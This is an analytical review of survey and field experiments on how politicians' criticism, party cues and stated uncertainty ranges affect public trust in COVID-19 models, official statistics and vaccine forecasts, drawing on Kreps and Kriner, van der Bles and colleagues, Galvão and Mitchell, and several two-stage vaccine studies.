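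Suppose a reader with no loyalty to either party thinks there is a 30% chance that the models are badly wrong. She believes that a Republican governor would criticize them 90% of the time if they were badly wrong and 80% of the time if they were fine. If a Republican governor criticizes them, her estimate should rise only to about 33%, because he would probably have done so anyway. She believes that a Democratic governor would criticize them 30% of the time if they were badly wrong and 5% of the time if they were fine, so criticism from a Democrat should raise her estimate from 30% to 72%.

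Surprise may explain why Democratic criticism worked, but it cannot explain all the results. Praise from a Republican governor should also be surprising, and therefore persuasive. If governors in the example always either criticize or defend the models, Republican praise should lower the reader's doubt from 30% to about 18%, more than Democratic praise would. But in the experiment, Republican governors who backed the science persuaded hardly anyone.

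Democrats became more favorable to the models after hearing Republicans criticize them, which is also hard to reconcile with the idea that people had already allowed for such criticism. If they had, hearing it should have changed nothing. Democrats instead reacted as people do to an ordinary cue from the opposing party. The small average effect could therefore hide opposite movements, with support for the models rising among Democrats and falling among some Republicans.

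Party cues alone can explain much of the pattern. Democrats were the models' main supporters, so they had the most support to lose, and a Democratic governor was the person most likely to change their minds. If party cues caused the fall in support after Cuomo's criticism, it should have come mostly from Democrats. If surprise mattered, support should have fallen among Republicans and independents too, because a Democrat criticizing the models was informative to everyone. The average fall of 13% is consistent with both explanations.

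Kriner concluded in the release that "the onus is on Democrats to be particularly careful" in how they talk about COVID-19 science. This is good advice for keeping support high, but less good if support should depend on how well the models perform. The models had performed badly for New York by the time Cuomo complained, so a respondent who concluded from his remark that officials should rely on them a little less was arguably better informed than before. Kreps and Kriner's questions count both that response and an unfair loss of confidence as a fall in support.

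### Using doubt as a weapon

Press accounts of the study describe politicians who "weaponize" uncertainty, which Medical News Today explains as using a model's uncertainty to discredit its predictions. Political scientists usually call this *politicization*, and the idea predates the pandemic. In *Counteracting the Politicization of Science*, Bolsen and Druckman (2015) start from a finding that scientists reached by sound methods, often one that most of the field accepts. Someone politicizes it by playing up the uncertainty that all scientific findings have, so that people doubt that scientists agree, usually in pursuit of another goal.

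Politicization in this sense can come from an interest group or a neighbor as well as a politician. Models really are uncertain, so everything the speaker claims may be true. This distinguishes politicization from misinformation and explains why fact-checking doesn't help much. Climate change is the standard example. Opponents of climate policy cite the remaining uncertainty in warming projections, which climate scientists themselves publish, as if it undermined the agreement that humans cause warming.

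The definition fits the COVID-19 models of spring 2020 poorly, because modelers disagreed too widely to have a consensus that anyone could cast doubt on. Cornyn's tweet and Cuomo's complaint both criticized models, but only motive separates politicization from a fair warning. Respondents cannot see a critic's motive, so they may infer it from the critic's party, which is another way of stating Kreps and Kriner's mechanism.

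Bolsen and Druckman also tested remedies, in survey experiments on fracking and carbon nanotubes, two energy technologies that were new to most people. They told some respondents, before showing them the politicized version, that scientists agreed and that they should dismiss claims to the contrary. Others received the same message afterward. The message helped in both cases, but it helped more when it came first. They argue that people judge new information by the opinion they already hold, and so distrust a later message that contradicts the first.

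### One figure, a range, or a catastrophe

Other comparisons left out politicians' party labels and varied how a text treated uncertainty. A message about a model can ignore uncertainty by giving a single number of expected infections or deaths, or acknowledge it by giving a range. HealthExec reports that giving the range lowered support for science-based policy. Medical News Today similarly reports that people tended to trust the science less when politicians spelled out its uncertainty.

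Most studies of ranges have found otherwise. *Communication of Statistics and Evidence in Times of Crisis* (2023), a review of this research, concludes that a numeric range around an estimate mostly leaves trust intact, while vague verbal caveats such as "some uncertainty" are more likely to reduce it. The conflict may be smaller than it looks, because Kreps and Kriner asked whether officials should use the models to make policy. A wide range is a reason to hesitate over that, even if a reader trusts the modelers as much as before. The models in their experiments also forecast an epidemic, while many of the other experiments used figures about the past, such as unemployment rates, where a range usually describes only sampling error.

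Average effects can also mislead because people with different prior beliefs may react to uncertainty in opposite ways. Dries, McDowell and colleagues (2025), in *The effect of uncertainty communication on public trust depends on belief–evidence consistency*, expected a statement of uncertainty to reduce trust most among people whose prior beliefs the evidence supports. Someone who feared the virus may have seen the range around a frightening projection as backing away from it, while a skeptic may have welcomed the range as an admission of doubt. In a mixed sample these reactions partly cancel out, and the average depends on how many people of each kind the survey recruited. In May 2020, people who already believed the projections may well have been the larger group.

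Alarming messages produced the largest effect that the press reported. Kreps and Kriner call a message *catastrophizing* when it presents the worst possibility as very likely. Their example is an April article in The Atlantic that described Georgia's early reopening as an "experiment in human sacrifice". According to the release, such messages raised support for using models to guide policy by 21%, mostly among people who knew less about science. HealthExec reported the 21% without naming the type of message, saying only that a "type of COVID-19 communication" increases support.

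Like the 13%, the 21% could be percentage points or a relative rise, and the release doesn't name the comparison group. The experiments also included a measured message that admitted uncertainty. If that message lowered support, comparing the alarming message with it would make alarm look more effective than comparing it with no message about uncertainty. The concentration of the effect among less literate people gives a clue to the unit. If support rose by 21 points overall and nearly all of the rise came from the less literate half of the sample, support in that half must have risen by about 40 points after people read one short text, which few single messages achieve. A relative rise of 21%, from 60% to about 73%, would need a rise of about 25 points in the same half, which is still very large.

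People with little scientific training could respond more for several reasons. Kriner's explanation is that the public struggles with uncertainty, and a person who doesn't expect a projection to have a range may take confidence as a sign of knowledge. Readers who know how models work would discount the same confident claim. But readers with less training may also have started with lower support, leaving more room for it to rise. Alarm may also have worked by raising the stakes, since a reader who learns that reopening might kill thousands has a reason to want officials to consult the models even if she thinks no better of the models than before. The outcome Kreps and Kriner measured does not distinguish greater trust from greater fear.

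### What a reversal does, and what the study advises

Kreps and Kriner also tested how people respond when the science changes. Medical News Today describes differently framed texts about policies that were reversed after new findings, while Dolan describes reversals in the predictions themselves. People who read about a reversal had less trust in science. HealthExec reports that trust also suffers when a stark projection doesn't come to pass. The gain from an alarming projection is therefore likely to be temporary, because the most extreme projections are the most likely to need revising.

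The release's title, which says that sensational communication "erodes confidence in science", is easy to misread because sensational messages raised support in the experiment that tested them. Kreps and Kriner expect the erosion later, after the prediction has failed. Kriner told Dolan that such messages "can rally public support in the short term" but may do harm in the long run, as new data challenge the old recommendations.

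Kreps and Kriner recommend acknowledging uncertainty and explaining it. In a passage HealthExec quotes, they write that "acknowledging and contextualizing uncertainty may minimize public backlash" if projections later change a great deal. Dolan reports nearly the reverse, that Kreps wanted scientists to "sidestep uncertainty altogether", but then quotes her asking them to admit that models are "simplifications of reality" and a best estimate with many moving parts. In the release, Kreps also calls acknowledging uncertainty the more accurate way to talk about models.

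Kreps went further in the release, claiming that leaders and the media can acknowledge uncertainty without undermining confidence in science. That is hard to reconcile with the lower support among people who read a range, unless an accompanying explanation prevents that drop in support. This is plausible, because a range alone may lead readers to conclude that nobody knows, while a sentence explaining that every model has a range, and that the decision looks sensible at either end, helps them interpret it. But the advice then depends on wording that politicians and headline writers will usually cut.

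There is less evidence for the long-run half of the advice than for the short-run half. Scientific American's *Leading with the Unknowns in COVID-19 Models* makes the same case, that a clear statement of uncertainty may be less reassuring but keeps people from blaming the forecaster when the model turns out wrong. But reading about a reversal in one text is not the same as planning for months around a number that then changes. Stedtnitz et al. gave people estimates for a COVID-19 vaccine and later a worse update, and found that reporting uncertainty with the first estimates did not significantly reduce confidence.

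### Other experiments on pandemic messages

Kreps and Kriner surveyed people at a single point, a few months into a new epidemic, and asked for their opinions right after they had read the text. Kriner told Dolan in October 2020 that he would like to see the same arguments tested again, now that the public had lived with the pandemic for longer and the science had become more political. The most similar later tests used different messages and often measured different outcomes, and they found that the speaker's identity had smaller or less clear effects.

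For *Partisan endorsement experiments do not affect mass opinion on COVID-19* (2021), Gadarian, Goodman and Pepinsky surveyed 3,000 Americans between 21 and 23 March 2020. Everyone read a warning from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC). Some versions added that Democrats in Congress, Republicans in Congress, or both supported it. Some also added President Trump's remark that many people would have the virus and "it's very mild". None of these additions changed respondents' trust in eight agencies and officials or their views on twenty policies. The researchers had registered their analysis plan in advance.

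This null result is fairly consistent with Kreps and Kriner's findings, though it is often taken as evidence that party cues did nothing early in the pandemic. Kreps and Kriner also found that support from Republicans changed little, and they think people had already allowed for Republican skepticism of the kind Trump expressed. Gadarian and colleagues had no group that read about a Democrat casting doubt on the CDC, the one case where Kreps and Kriner found a clear effect. About 750 people read each version of the endorsement, so Gadarian and colleagues could easily have detected a shift of 13 points.

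Gadarian and colleagues blame a saturated news environment, in which one more sentence from a politician has little effect. But in an unplanned analysis, they also found that Trump's remark lowered concern about the virus among Republicans, so the messages had some effect. Saturation can't be the full explanation, since the news was just as crowded when Kreps and Kriner found their effects. More likely, people already had firm views on trusting the CDC and closing schools. Most had never heard of epidemiological models before March, so their opinions about them were probably weaker and easier to change in either direction.

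Case, Eddy and colleagues (2021), in *The Effects of Source Cues and Issue Frames During COVID-19*, reported a similar result from an experiment on 20 May 2020, in the same weeks as Kreps and Kriner's. They showed 4,686 people short texts on isolating at home, releasing prisoners, delaying college football and voting by mail. The speaker was either an expert, such as a physician, or a non-expert, such as a recovering patient or a retired prison guard. The speaker cited either evidence or personal experience, and stressed either gains or losses. The researchers found no effect on opinion from any version, and could rule out effects larger than a quarter of a standard deviation. They dropped two of the four texts from the comparison of experts with non-experts because "Dr." had mistakenly been left in front of the non-experts' names. Ideology, age and choice of news channel explained most of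 the differences in opinion.

When politicians changed opinion, the effects were close in size to those Kreps and Kriner found, but not always in the direction that surprise would predict. *Endorsements vs. information* (Baxter-King, Coppock and colleagues, 2025) pooled ten experiments with 85,191 respondents from 2020 to 2022. In October 2020, Trump's endorsement made a hypothetical vaccine less attractive by 9 percentage points, with a 95% range of roughly 4 to 14. Democrats drove the fall, while strong Republicans became more willing to take the vaccine. This pattern is typical of a party cue and can occur without surprise. An endorsement from Anthony Fauci, then the government's best-known infectious disease expert, raised willingness by 5.5 points in both parties. The negative effect of Trump's endorsement disappeared when people read that Fauci had also endorsed the vaccine.

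By April 2021 the researchers were surveying only people who were still unvaccinated. An endorsement from President Biden lowered willingness to get vaccinated by about 10 points, and one from Barack Obama lowered it by 11. Neither party loyalty nor surprise explains why willingness fell among unvaccinated Democrats as well as Republicans. Fauci's endorsement no longer helped. Trump had attacked him strongly after losing the election, but Baxter-King and colleagues note that the two samples are too different to tell whether a change in Fauci's reputation explains the result.

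Nonpartisan bodies did better. In June 2021 the researchers asked people to choose a rule for wearing masks indoors, and for one group they added the words "Following CDC recommendations" to the rule the CDC favored. The words raised support for that rule by 6 points, from about 24%, equally among Republicans and Democrats. In September, after the CDC had reversed its recommendation because of a new variant, the same words raised support for the opposite rule by 1.5 points, again in both parties. This effect was smaller, but 68% already supported that rule, which left less room for an increase. A year after Kreps and Kriner's surveys, an agency's name could still raise support in both parties, even after the agency had publicly reversed its recommendation.

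### From opinions to behavior

None of these surveys shows that people act on what a politician tells them. The closest field test of an unexpected messenger is *Counter-stereotypical messaging and partisan cues*, by Larsen, Ryan and colleagues (2023). They edited clips of Trump recommending COVID-19 vaccination on Fox News into a 27-second video, and in October 2021 spent about $96,000 showing it on YouTube in 1,014 randomly chosen counties where vaccination lagged. They then compared official vaccination counts in those counties with counts in similar counties that did not receive the advertisement.

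They estimated about 103 additional vaccinations in the average treated county, or some 104,000 in total, at roughly a dollar each. The estimate is uncertain, with a 95% range from about 50 fewer vaccinations per county to about 260 more. When the researchers weighted counties by population, the effect was no longer distinguishable from zero, even by their looser standard for statistical significance. Counties where Trump had won by less responded more than his strongholds did. This fits better with people responding because they found the message unusual than with loyal supporters following their leader, though the trial was not designed to separate the two explanations.

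The trial by Larsen and colleagues tests a Republican who supports the science, which is the case that failed in Kreps and Kriner's surveys. Trump is a far stronger signal than an unnamed governor, so a weak positive result with him does not contradict the surveys. The trial also shows how much larger a study must be to find an effect on behavior, since Larsen and colleagues paid for 11.6 million advertisements and still could not rule out that the advertisements had no effect.

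If criticism has more effect when it is surprising, its effect also depends on what people expect from each party, and those expectations change. *An Experimental Study on how Messaging from CDC Affects Attitudes* describes how attacks on the CDC became a staple of Republican politics, from Trump calling its director "confused" in 2020 to House Republicans accusing a later director of misrepresenting vaccines in 2023. By Kreps and Kriner's reasoning, each year of these attacks made a new one from a Republican less informative. *Political polarization of trust in science* argues that liberals' trust rose while conservatives' fell, and that neither group's trust tracks how trustworthy science is. If so, by the early 2020s a Democrat's criticism would have been more surprising and more damaging than in 2020.

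A Republican administration has directed the federal health and statistical agencies since January 2025. People now expect Democrats, as the opposition, to question federal numbers, so by the same reasoning a Democrat who does so should persuade few people who do not already agree. The 13% that followed Cuomo's words dates from a time when his party was the models' main defender.

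## Experiments that print a range beside an official number

Kreps and Kriner studied models that politicians were already fighting over, but most research on stated uncertainty uses less contested material. Lammers, Ferrari and colleagues (2024) coded 413 experiments from this research in *Theories of Uncertainty Communication*. For official statistics, the best place to start is five experiments that van der Bles and colleagues ran in Britain with 5,780 people.

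### Tigers, temperatures and the unemployed

In the first experiment, 1,122 people each read about one of three estimates: 1,484,000 unemployed people in Britain, 2,226 tigers left in India, or a rise of 0.85°C in the earth's average surface temperature since 1880. A third saw only the estimate. Another third also saw a range, which for unemployment was "minimum 1,413,000 to maximum 1,555,000". The rest saw the estimate and, instead of a range, a sentence saying that there was "some uncertainty around this estimate" and that "it could be somewhat higher or lower". The table gives the average scores. The trust questions ran from 1 to 7, and the score for perceived uncertainty combined a seven-point question with a ten-point slider.

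| | Estimate alone | Estimate and range | Estimate and verbal caveat |
|---|---|---|---|
| How uncertain the number seemed | 4.14 | 4.78 | 5.82 |
| Trust in the number | 4.52 | 4.31 | 3.51 |
| Trust in the source | 4.55 | 4.58 | 4.19 |

Readers who saw the range rated the number as more uncertain, but their trust in it fell by only 0.21 points, which could be chance. The caveat lowered trust in the number by a full point and trust in the writers of the report by about a third of a point. The results were similar for numbers about tigers, unemployment and the climate.

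The researchers then tested whether the size of the uncertainty mattered. They showed 877 new people the unemployment figure with either a range or a verbal caveat. The range was the same as before, half as wide or twice as wide, and the caveat was that the number could be "slightly", "somewhat" or "a lot" higher or lower. The size barely changed how uncertain people thought the number was. They trusted the number a little more when the uncertainty was smallest than when it was in the middle (4.06 against 3.75), but trust was not clearly lower at the largest uncertainty than at either of the other two.

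These readers did badly if trust in a number should fall as its range widens, but they had little basis for judging the width. The widest range reached only about 10% above and below the estimate, and few people know how accurate an unemployment count usually is. Other research has found that width matters more. *Uncertainty communication, trust and health promotion*, an overview for people who work in public health, concludes that audiences may receive guidance better when its range is narrow.

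### Seven ways to write the same doubt

A third experiment used a far more uncertain number, a fall in unemployment of 116,000 in a year, with a range of 17,000 to 215,000. Van der Bles and colleagues put it in a short news story, and 1,200 people read either a version that left out the uncertainty or one of seven that included it.

Four of the seven formats lowered trust in the number by about half a point: the verbal caveat, the range without the 116,000, "116,000 (±99,000)", and the same with "estimated" in front. But "116,000 (range between 17,000 and 215,000)" lowered trust by only 0.10 points, although it gives the same information as the plus-or-minus version. Van der Bles and colleagues recommend this format, an estimate followed by a range, for news reports.

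The evidence that a numeric range preserves trust better than the plus-or-minus form is weak. With 150 people per version, the 95% interval for the range's effect on trust ran from a loss of 0.56 points to a gain of 0.36, so it could reduce trust as much as the other versions did. In a later experiment on migration figures, neither form significantly reduced trust in the number.

The word "estimated" alone changed neither trust nor how uncertain people thought the number was. The same was true of "around" in the migration experiment. Agencies and newspapers that rely on such words to convey uncertainty are therefore probably failing to do so for most readers.

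The researchers pooled their four online experiments to get a firmer answer. A range beside the estimate reduced trust in the number by 0.15 standard deviations, a small loss that none of the experiments could detect by itself. The verbal caveat reduced trust in the number by 0.55. Trust in the source fell by 0.03 with the range, which is indistinguishable from zero, and by 0.21 with the caveat. The researchers never found that stating uncertainty raised trust.

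### Why a vague caveat costs more than a range

Van der Bles and colleagues suggest that stating uncertainty precisely protects trust in the publisher. People dislike ambiguity, and a publisher who can say how far off a number might be looks more competent than one who can only say that it might be off. A range can also reassure readers. If they see 1,413,000 to 1,555,000, they learn that the unemployment figure is probably within 5% of the truth, but if they see only "somewhat higher or lower", they may imagine a much larger error.

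This explanation is plausible but incomplete. If the problem were only that readers imagine too large an error, replacing "somewhat" with "slightly" should have helped a lot, but it helped only a little. Prominence may also matter. The caveat was a whole sentence containing the word "uncertainty", whereas the range was in brackets, where readers can skim past it. In the third experiment, a milder sentence that used "there is a range around this figure" instead of the word "uncertainty" lowered ratings by 0.37 points, a drop the researchers could not distinguish from chance.

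None of these experiments gave the range a full sentence, so they can't show whether vagueness or prominence lowers trust. Both explanations count against a bare caveat, but they have different implications for an agency that puts the range in its headline. If prominence lowers trust, the range would lower it more in a headline than it did in brackets.

### A number that people argue about

The fourth experiment used migration because few people have strong feelings about tiger counts. A sample of 1,050 adults, matched to the British population by age, gender and region, read that 101,000 more people had come to Britain from the European Union in 2017 than had left. Some saw a range of 68,000 to 132,000, and others saw a plus-or-minus margin, the word "around" or a verbal caveat. As the researchers had predicted in their preregistration, the caveat reduced trust in the number, from 3.90 to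 3.28, and the two numerical formats did not significantly reduce it. No version changed trust in the civil servants responsible for the figures.

Before reading, people had said whether they thought immigration was good for Britain's economy, culture and life in general. Those who viewed immigration favorably trusted the number roughly half a point more than those who did not, and they also trusted the civil servants more. But both groups responded to the range and the caveat in much the same way. Van der Bles and colleagues conclude that there is little sign of people using uncertainty as an excuse to dismiss a number they dislike.

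That conclusion goes further than the evidence. Each camp had only about 105 people per version, so the researchers could easily have missed a difference of less than half a point in how the two camps responded. The story was also ambiguous, because it described the figure as the lowest since 2013 but added that migrants were still increasing the population. An opponent of immigration could take that as good or bad news. This made the story a poor test of Dries and colleagues' idea that the match between evidence and prior beliefs matters, since such a test needs a figure that clearly favors one side.

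### On the BBC News website

The fifth experiment took place on the BBC's news website, in a story published on 15 October 2019 about the monthly labor figures. The story began by reporting that unemployment had unexpectedly risen to 3.9% from 3.8%. The website randomly assigned readers to see that sentence unchanged, with "an estimated 3.9%", or with "an estimated 3.9% (between 3.7% and 4.1%)". Readers could take a two-minute survey through a link after the first paragraph.

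The range made the number seem slightly more uncertain, with an average rating of 3.56 against 3.31 without it. Trust in the number did not change significantly, and neither did people's opinion of the statisticians or the journalist. This is surprising because the range included 3.8%, so the rise in unemployment that the story reported might not have happened. Either readers did not realize this or they did not hold it against anyone.

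However, the people who clicked on the link were unusual. Nearly three quarters were men, and about the same share had a university degree. They rated the statisticians' trustworthiness at 5.28 out of 7 on average, well above the ratings in the online experiments. The result shows that a range does not reduce trust among people who already trust the statistics.

### Twelve countries in the spring of 2020

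Kerr and colleagues repeated the same comparison in 12 countries, using their statement that about 17% of people in their seventies who catch COVID-19 need hospital care. They surveyed 3,002 people in France and between 600 and 710 in each of Australia, China, Germany, Italy, Japan, Mexico, South Korea, Spain, Sweden, the United Kingdom and the United States. Adding the range of 10% to 34% reduced trust in the number by 0.15 points on the seven-point scale, and adding the caveat reduced it by 0.26. Trust in the people who produced the number fell by 0.06 with the range, which could be due to chance, and by 0.12 with the caveat.

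These losses are smaller than those in the early British experiments, particularly for the caveat. People in the first months of a new disease may already have assumed that its statistics were rough, and so learned less from the caveat, though the study did not test this. The effects on trust in the number were similar across countries except in South Korea, where the range reduced trust more. South Koreans score high on a survey index of how uncomfortable a society is with uncertainty, but so do the Japanese and the French, who did not react this way.

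In May 2020 the team ran a second study, with 2,309 people in the UK, to find out whether people treat uncertainty about the future differently from uncertainty about the past. Half read that about 555 people a day had died of COVID-19 in the past week, and some of these readers also saw a range of 439 to 698. The others read that modelers expected about 591 deaths a day in the coming week, with a range of 371 to 1,081. The range for the future was wider because the researchers would not show people invented statistics in a pandemic and used Imperial College's figures for both groups.

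The caveat reduced trust in the number from 4.12 to 3.76, while with the range it was 4.23. Neither affected trust in the source, and it made no difference whether the deaths had already happened. By Kerr and colleagues' account, Kreps and Kriner found a conflicting result: people had less general trust in scientists when they read a range of future deaths instead of a single figure. The difference between past and future deaths doesn't seem to explain the conflict, but the studies also used different questions and took place in different countries. A person may think no worse of "the people responsible for producing this number" and still come to doubt scientists in general.

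In the British study, people who saw the range rated the number as no more uncertain than people who saw none did. Perhaps the range matched what they had already assumed, or they did not take it in. If they did not take it in, the finding that the range did not harm trust is weak evidence of how it would affect trust among readers who do.

The Royal Society's press release, *Numbers speak louder than words when communicating uncertainty in statistics*, states without qualification that vague expressions of uncertainty make people rate the source as less trustworthy. The pooled 12-country sample supports this, but the second study doesn't, and in Britain van der Bles and colleagues saw the effect clearly in only one of their four online experiments. There is much stronger evidence that a caveat lowers trust in the number itself.

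### What a loss of 0.15 points looks like

The control group averaged 4.28, and people who saw the range averaged 4.13. The same difference would appear if 15 of every 100 people who saw the range had lowered their answer by one step, say from 5 to 4, and the other 85 had answered as they would have without it.

If someone drew one reader at random from each group and split ties evenly, the one who had seen the range would have the lower score about 53 times in 100, compared with 50 if the range had no effect. For the verbal caveat in the first British experiment, which lowered scores by a whole point, the figure would be about 70.

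Someone who discussed the number with a few dozen readers would not notice a 0.15 drop in trust. To have an 80% chance of detecting it, an agency would have to survey about 1,200 people who had seen the range and another 1,200 who had not. The drop is also less than a third of the gap in trust between people who like immigration and people who don't, which existed before anyone saw a range. For most agencies, then, the immediate loss of trust from printing a range is too small to justify leaving it out.

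### Britain's growth figures

Galvão and Mitchell (2022), in *Communicating Data Uncertainty*, tested whether people understand a range printed beside an official estimate of gross domestic product (GDP), the total output of the economy. Britain's Office for National Statistics (ONS) funded the work. The researchers surveyed 3,045 adults in November 2018, when the ONS had just estimated annual growth at 1.5%, and 4,201 in August 2020, when it had estimated a fall of 21.7%.

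The researchers based their ranges on past revisions. Over 20 years, the gap between the first estimate of growth and the estimate four years later had a standard deviation of 0.8 percentage points. If future revisions are like past ones, a first estimate of 1.5% has a 60% chance of ending up between 0.8% and 2.2%. Some people saw only the estimate. Others read that growth was "about" 1.5%, and some of them also read that the estimate "is likely to be revised as updated information becomes available". Other groups saw that sentence with the 60% range, a shaded strip or a bell curve.

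People who saw only the estimate expected some error but had little idea how much. On average, they put the chance that growth had been exactly 1.5% at about 50%, while the chance that the final figure would still round to 1.5% was about 5%, based on past revisions. The researchers also asked for the highest and lowest figures that would not surprise people. In 2018 the typical gap between the two was 1 percentage point, whereas a 95% range would be about 3 points wide. In 2020 the typical gap was 10 points.

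The numerical formats brought these guesses closer to the truth. In 2018 the bell curve widened the average gap, and in 2020 the 60% range and the shaded strip each narrowed it by about 3.5 points, from an average of 12. The verbal versions made little difference in either year. This supports part of van der Bles and colleagues' explanation, because it shows that readers given only words have to guess the size of the error and are often far off.

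The gains in understanding were modest. One question asked for the chance that growth was between 1.2% and 1.8%, and the right answer was 30%. Only 10% of the control group picked it from seven options, fewer than random guessing would produce. The 60% range raised that share by 4 percentage points in 2018 and 7 in 2020. Most of the improvement came from people who had heard of the ONS, trusted it and knew what GDP was. When the researchers asked people in 2020 to assign probabilities to possible outcomes, the numerical formats barely improved everyone else's answers, and the verbal formats made them worse.

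Galvão and Mitchell conclude that numerical ranges do not reduce trust in the ONS, but they measured this indirectly. They asked about trust before showing people any version of the estimate, and afterward asked why the ONS revises its figures. In 2018, among people who had seen only the estimate, 26% blamed vested interests, 10% blamed mistakes, and half said the ONS revises its figures because more information becomes available. Neither the ranges nor the warning about revisions made people significantly more suspicious. The margin of error was about 6 percentage points, so the surveys rule out a large rise in suspicion but not a small one.

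The ONS had drawn on an earlier version of this work in April 2020, when it proposed publishing a chart with ranges around its recent growth estimates. The researchers included that chart in their second survey. It narrowed people's guesses by less than half as much as the 60% range did, and it did not significantly improve the probabilities they gave. The chart's scale had to fit a fall of more than 20%, so a range of less than a percentage point either side would have been almost invisible.

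### What the reviews add

The broadest evidence on trust in the source comes from *The impact of uncertainty communication on trust in its sources* (Dries, Schneider and colleagues, 2026), which combined 28 studies that had compared a message with stated uncertainty to one without it. Stating uncertainty had no overall effect on trust, and 23 of the 28 studies had found no effect individually.

Reviews that separate kinds of uncertainty find small effects in both directions. Gustafson and Rice (2020), in *A Review of the Effects of Uncertainty in Public Science Communication*, found that error ranges and probabilities had positive effects or none, while reports of disagreement among scientists never had positive effects. Guo, Liu and Chen (2025), in *A Meta-Analysis Synthesizing the Effects of Three Uncertainty Types in Science Communication*, pooled 43 articles and found that admitting gaps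 in knowledge raised credibility by 0.09 standard deviations. Reporting error ranges and similar technical uncertainty did not change credibility but made attitudes less favorable by 0.15 standard deviations, and reporting scientific disagreement made them less favorable by 0.12.

An average of zero may again hide opposite reactions. In their 2019 review, van der Bles and colleagues describe studies by Johnson and Slovic in which people read a government agency's discussion of a range for a health risk. Depending on the study, 25% to 49% of participants took the range as a sign of honesty and competence, while 8% to 20% took it as a sign of dishonesty and incompetence. *What Affects Perceived Trustworthiness of Online Medical Information* suggests that a single person can also see a source as more honest but less competent. This did not happen among the BBC readers, whose separate ratings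 of the statisticians' competence and trustworthiness were closely related and did not change with the range.

### No opponent and no outcome

None of these experiments included an opponent who attacks the number, and all of them showed people both ends of the range at once. In real life, if unemployment is estimated to have fallen by between 17,000 and 215,000, a minister can quote the higher figure and a critic the lower one.

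The experiments also included few people hostile to the source of the official number. In Galvão and Mitchell's two surveys, about 2% of respondents, or 139 people, said they greatly distrusted the Office for National Statistics. They were spread over 14 groups, which leaves far too few in each to show how a hostile audience reads a range.

Participants also never found out whether the number was right. Those who read that modelers expected 591 deaths a day did not come back a week later to compare that with the actual toll, and those who read about growth of 1.5% never saw the ONS revise it. The experiments therefore could not test van der Bles's warning, in the Nuffield Foundation's *Uncertainty about facts can be reported without damaging public trust in news*, that reporting rough estimates as absolutes "may produce negative sentiment if people end up feeling misled". Kerr and colleagues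 ask whether admitting uncertainty would still protect the publisher in the harder case where the true value falls outside the published range, as it did for IHME in most states in the spring of 2020, a question they could not answer with their data.

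## Experiments in which the forecast later turns out wrong

A few researchers have run *two-stage experiments*, in which people read a claim and rate it or its source, then learn that the claim was too optimistic or wrong and answer again. Most of these experiments use an imaginary COVID-19 vaccine, because giving people false figures about a real one would be unethical.

### A vaccine that worked less well than announced

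In November 2020, before most people had heard how well the real vaccines worked, Batteux, Bilovich and colleagues (2022), in *Negative consequences of failing to communicate uncertainties during a pandemic*, asked 328 British adults to imagine a government representative announcing a vaccine on the news. In one version, the representative confirmed that the vaccine was "60% effective", said there was a very good chance it would work for the listener, and promised that the government would be able to lift its restrictions. In the other, the representative said that it was "between 50% and 70% effective", that the data did not allow a more precise estimate, that there might be unknowns, and that the government "may" be able to lift restrictions. Both groups then read that, a week later, the most reliable international research put its effectiveness nearer to 40%.

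The researchers had predicted that the uncertain announcement would lower trust at first, but both groups trusted the representative equally after the announcement. Trust fell in both groups after the 40% figure, but it fell further among people who had read the confident version, leaving their trust 0.34 standard deviations lower than the other group's (95% interval 0.12 to 0.55). If one person were picked at random from each group, the reader of the uncertain version would be the more trusting about 60% of the time. Willingness to get vaccinated also fell further after the confident version, although the final gap between the groups, 0.20 standard deviations, could be due to chance.

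The two announcements differed in several ways, so the researchers acknowledge that they cannot tell whether the range, the explanation or the more cautious promises protected trust. The confident version was also unusually strong, because statistical agencies seldom "confirm" a number and instead print it without its error. In their 2026 review, Dries and colleagues identify this as a general problem, because some experiments compare a message about uncertainty with a claim of certainty, and others with a message that doesn't mention uncertainty. An agency that prints an estimate without its error may lose less trust than this representative did.

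In a larger experiment, *Public reactions to communication of uncertainty*, Stedtnitz, Szewach and Johns surveyed 2,165 British adults on 22 December 2020. The comparison group read only that tests had shown a vaccine to be 90% effective. A second group also read that the true figure was very likely to be between 83% and 97%, and a third read the estimate and range with an explanation of why nobody could be exact. After answering some questions about themselves, all three groups read that a few months of use had shown the vaccine to be 83% effective, the bottom of the range.

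After the update, people who had seen the range were more willing to take the vaccine than people who had seen only the 90%, by 0.28 points on a scale from 0 to 6. But a gap of 0.16 points, which could be due to chance, already existed before the update, so the drop in each group's willingness is a better measure. Willingness fell 0.12 points less among people who had seen the range than among those who had seen only the 90%, and 0.20 points less among people who had seen the range with an explanation. In a parallel test, the rate of serious side effects rose from an estimated 2 in 10,000, with a range of 1 to 6, to 6 in 10,000. The drops in willingness were then smaller by 0.05 and 0.07 points, differences too small to distinguish from chance.

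The effects are small partly because the bad news was mild. The update described 83% as "a very high effectiveness rate", and average willingness across the whole experiment fell by only 0.14 points, so there was little loss to prevent. The researchers did not measure trust in the manufacturer after the update.

Charlotte Dries, who led the 2026 review, had earlier tested how trust in a source changes when its claim turns out to be completely wrong. She described the experiment in an interview with the science magazine Undark, *Uncertainty, Science, and Public Health Communication* (2024). Her team showed 800 people a statement from a health authority that an invented vaccine, CraVAX, had no apparent link to inflammation of the heart muscle. One version expressed no doubt, one expressed doubt without giving a reason, and two explained the doubt, one by the small number of people vaccinated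 so far and the other by the difficulty of tracking patients. All the participants then read new evidence that the statement was incorrect. The team concluded that stating uncertainty "buffers against a loss of trust when evidence changes". Dries called the set-up very artificial, and her participants were mostly young and educated.

### Why a range might protect trust

Stedtnitz and colleagues explain the benefit of giving a range by noting that people pay more attention to news that falls outside their expectations, and change their beliefs more in response. Someone who has read "between 83% and 97%" already knows that 83% is possible, so a later update to that figure is less surprising and seems less like a broken promise.

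To test this, they asked people to compare the vaccine after the update with what the manufacturers had said before. Among those who had seen only the 90%, 11% said it was about as effective, compared with 30% of those who had also seen the range. This supports the explanation, but about 60% of the people who had seen the range still said the vaccine was less effective than claimed. Most readers apparently took the 90% as what the manufacturers had promised. The question may measure how well people remembered the first text as much as how surprised they were.

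Another possible explanation is that a publisher who admits doubt may seem honest, and people may blame the evidence instead of the publisher if the number turns out wrong. Batteux and colleagues similarly suggest that people may see unwarranted certainty as an attempt to mislead them.

The two explanations differ most when the outcome falls outside the range. If the answer is 40%, a range of 50% to 70% should help little if ranges work only by preparing people for the values inside them, but it should still help if they work by showing candor. In the British trial, trust held up better after the uncertain announcement even though the outcome, 40%, was well outside the stated range. That favors candor, but the announcement also included a general warning about things nobody knew yet, which covers any outcome. None of these experiments gave a range without such a warning and then reported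 an outcome outside it, as happened to IHME.

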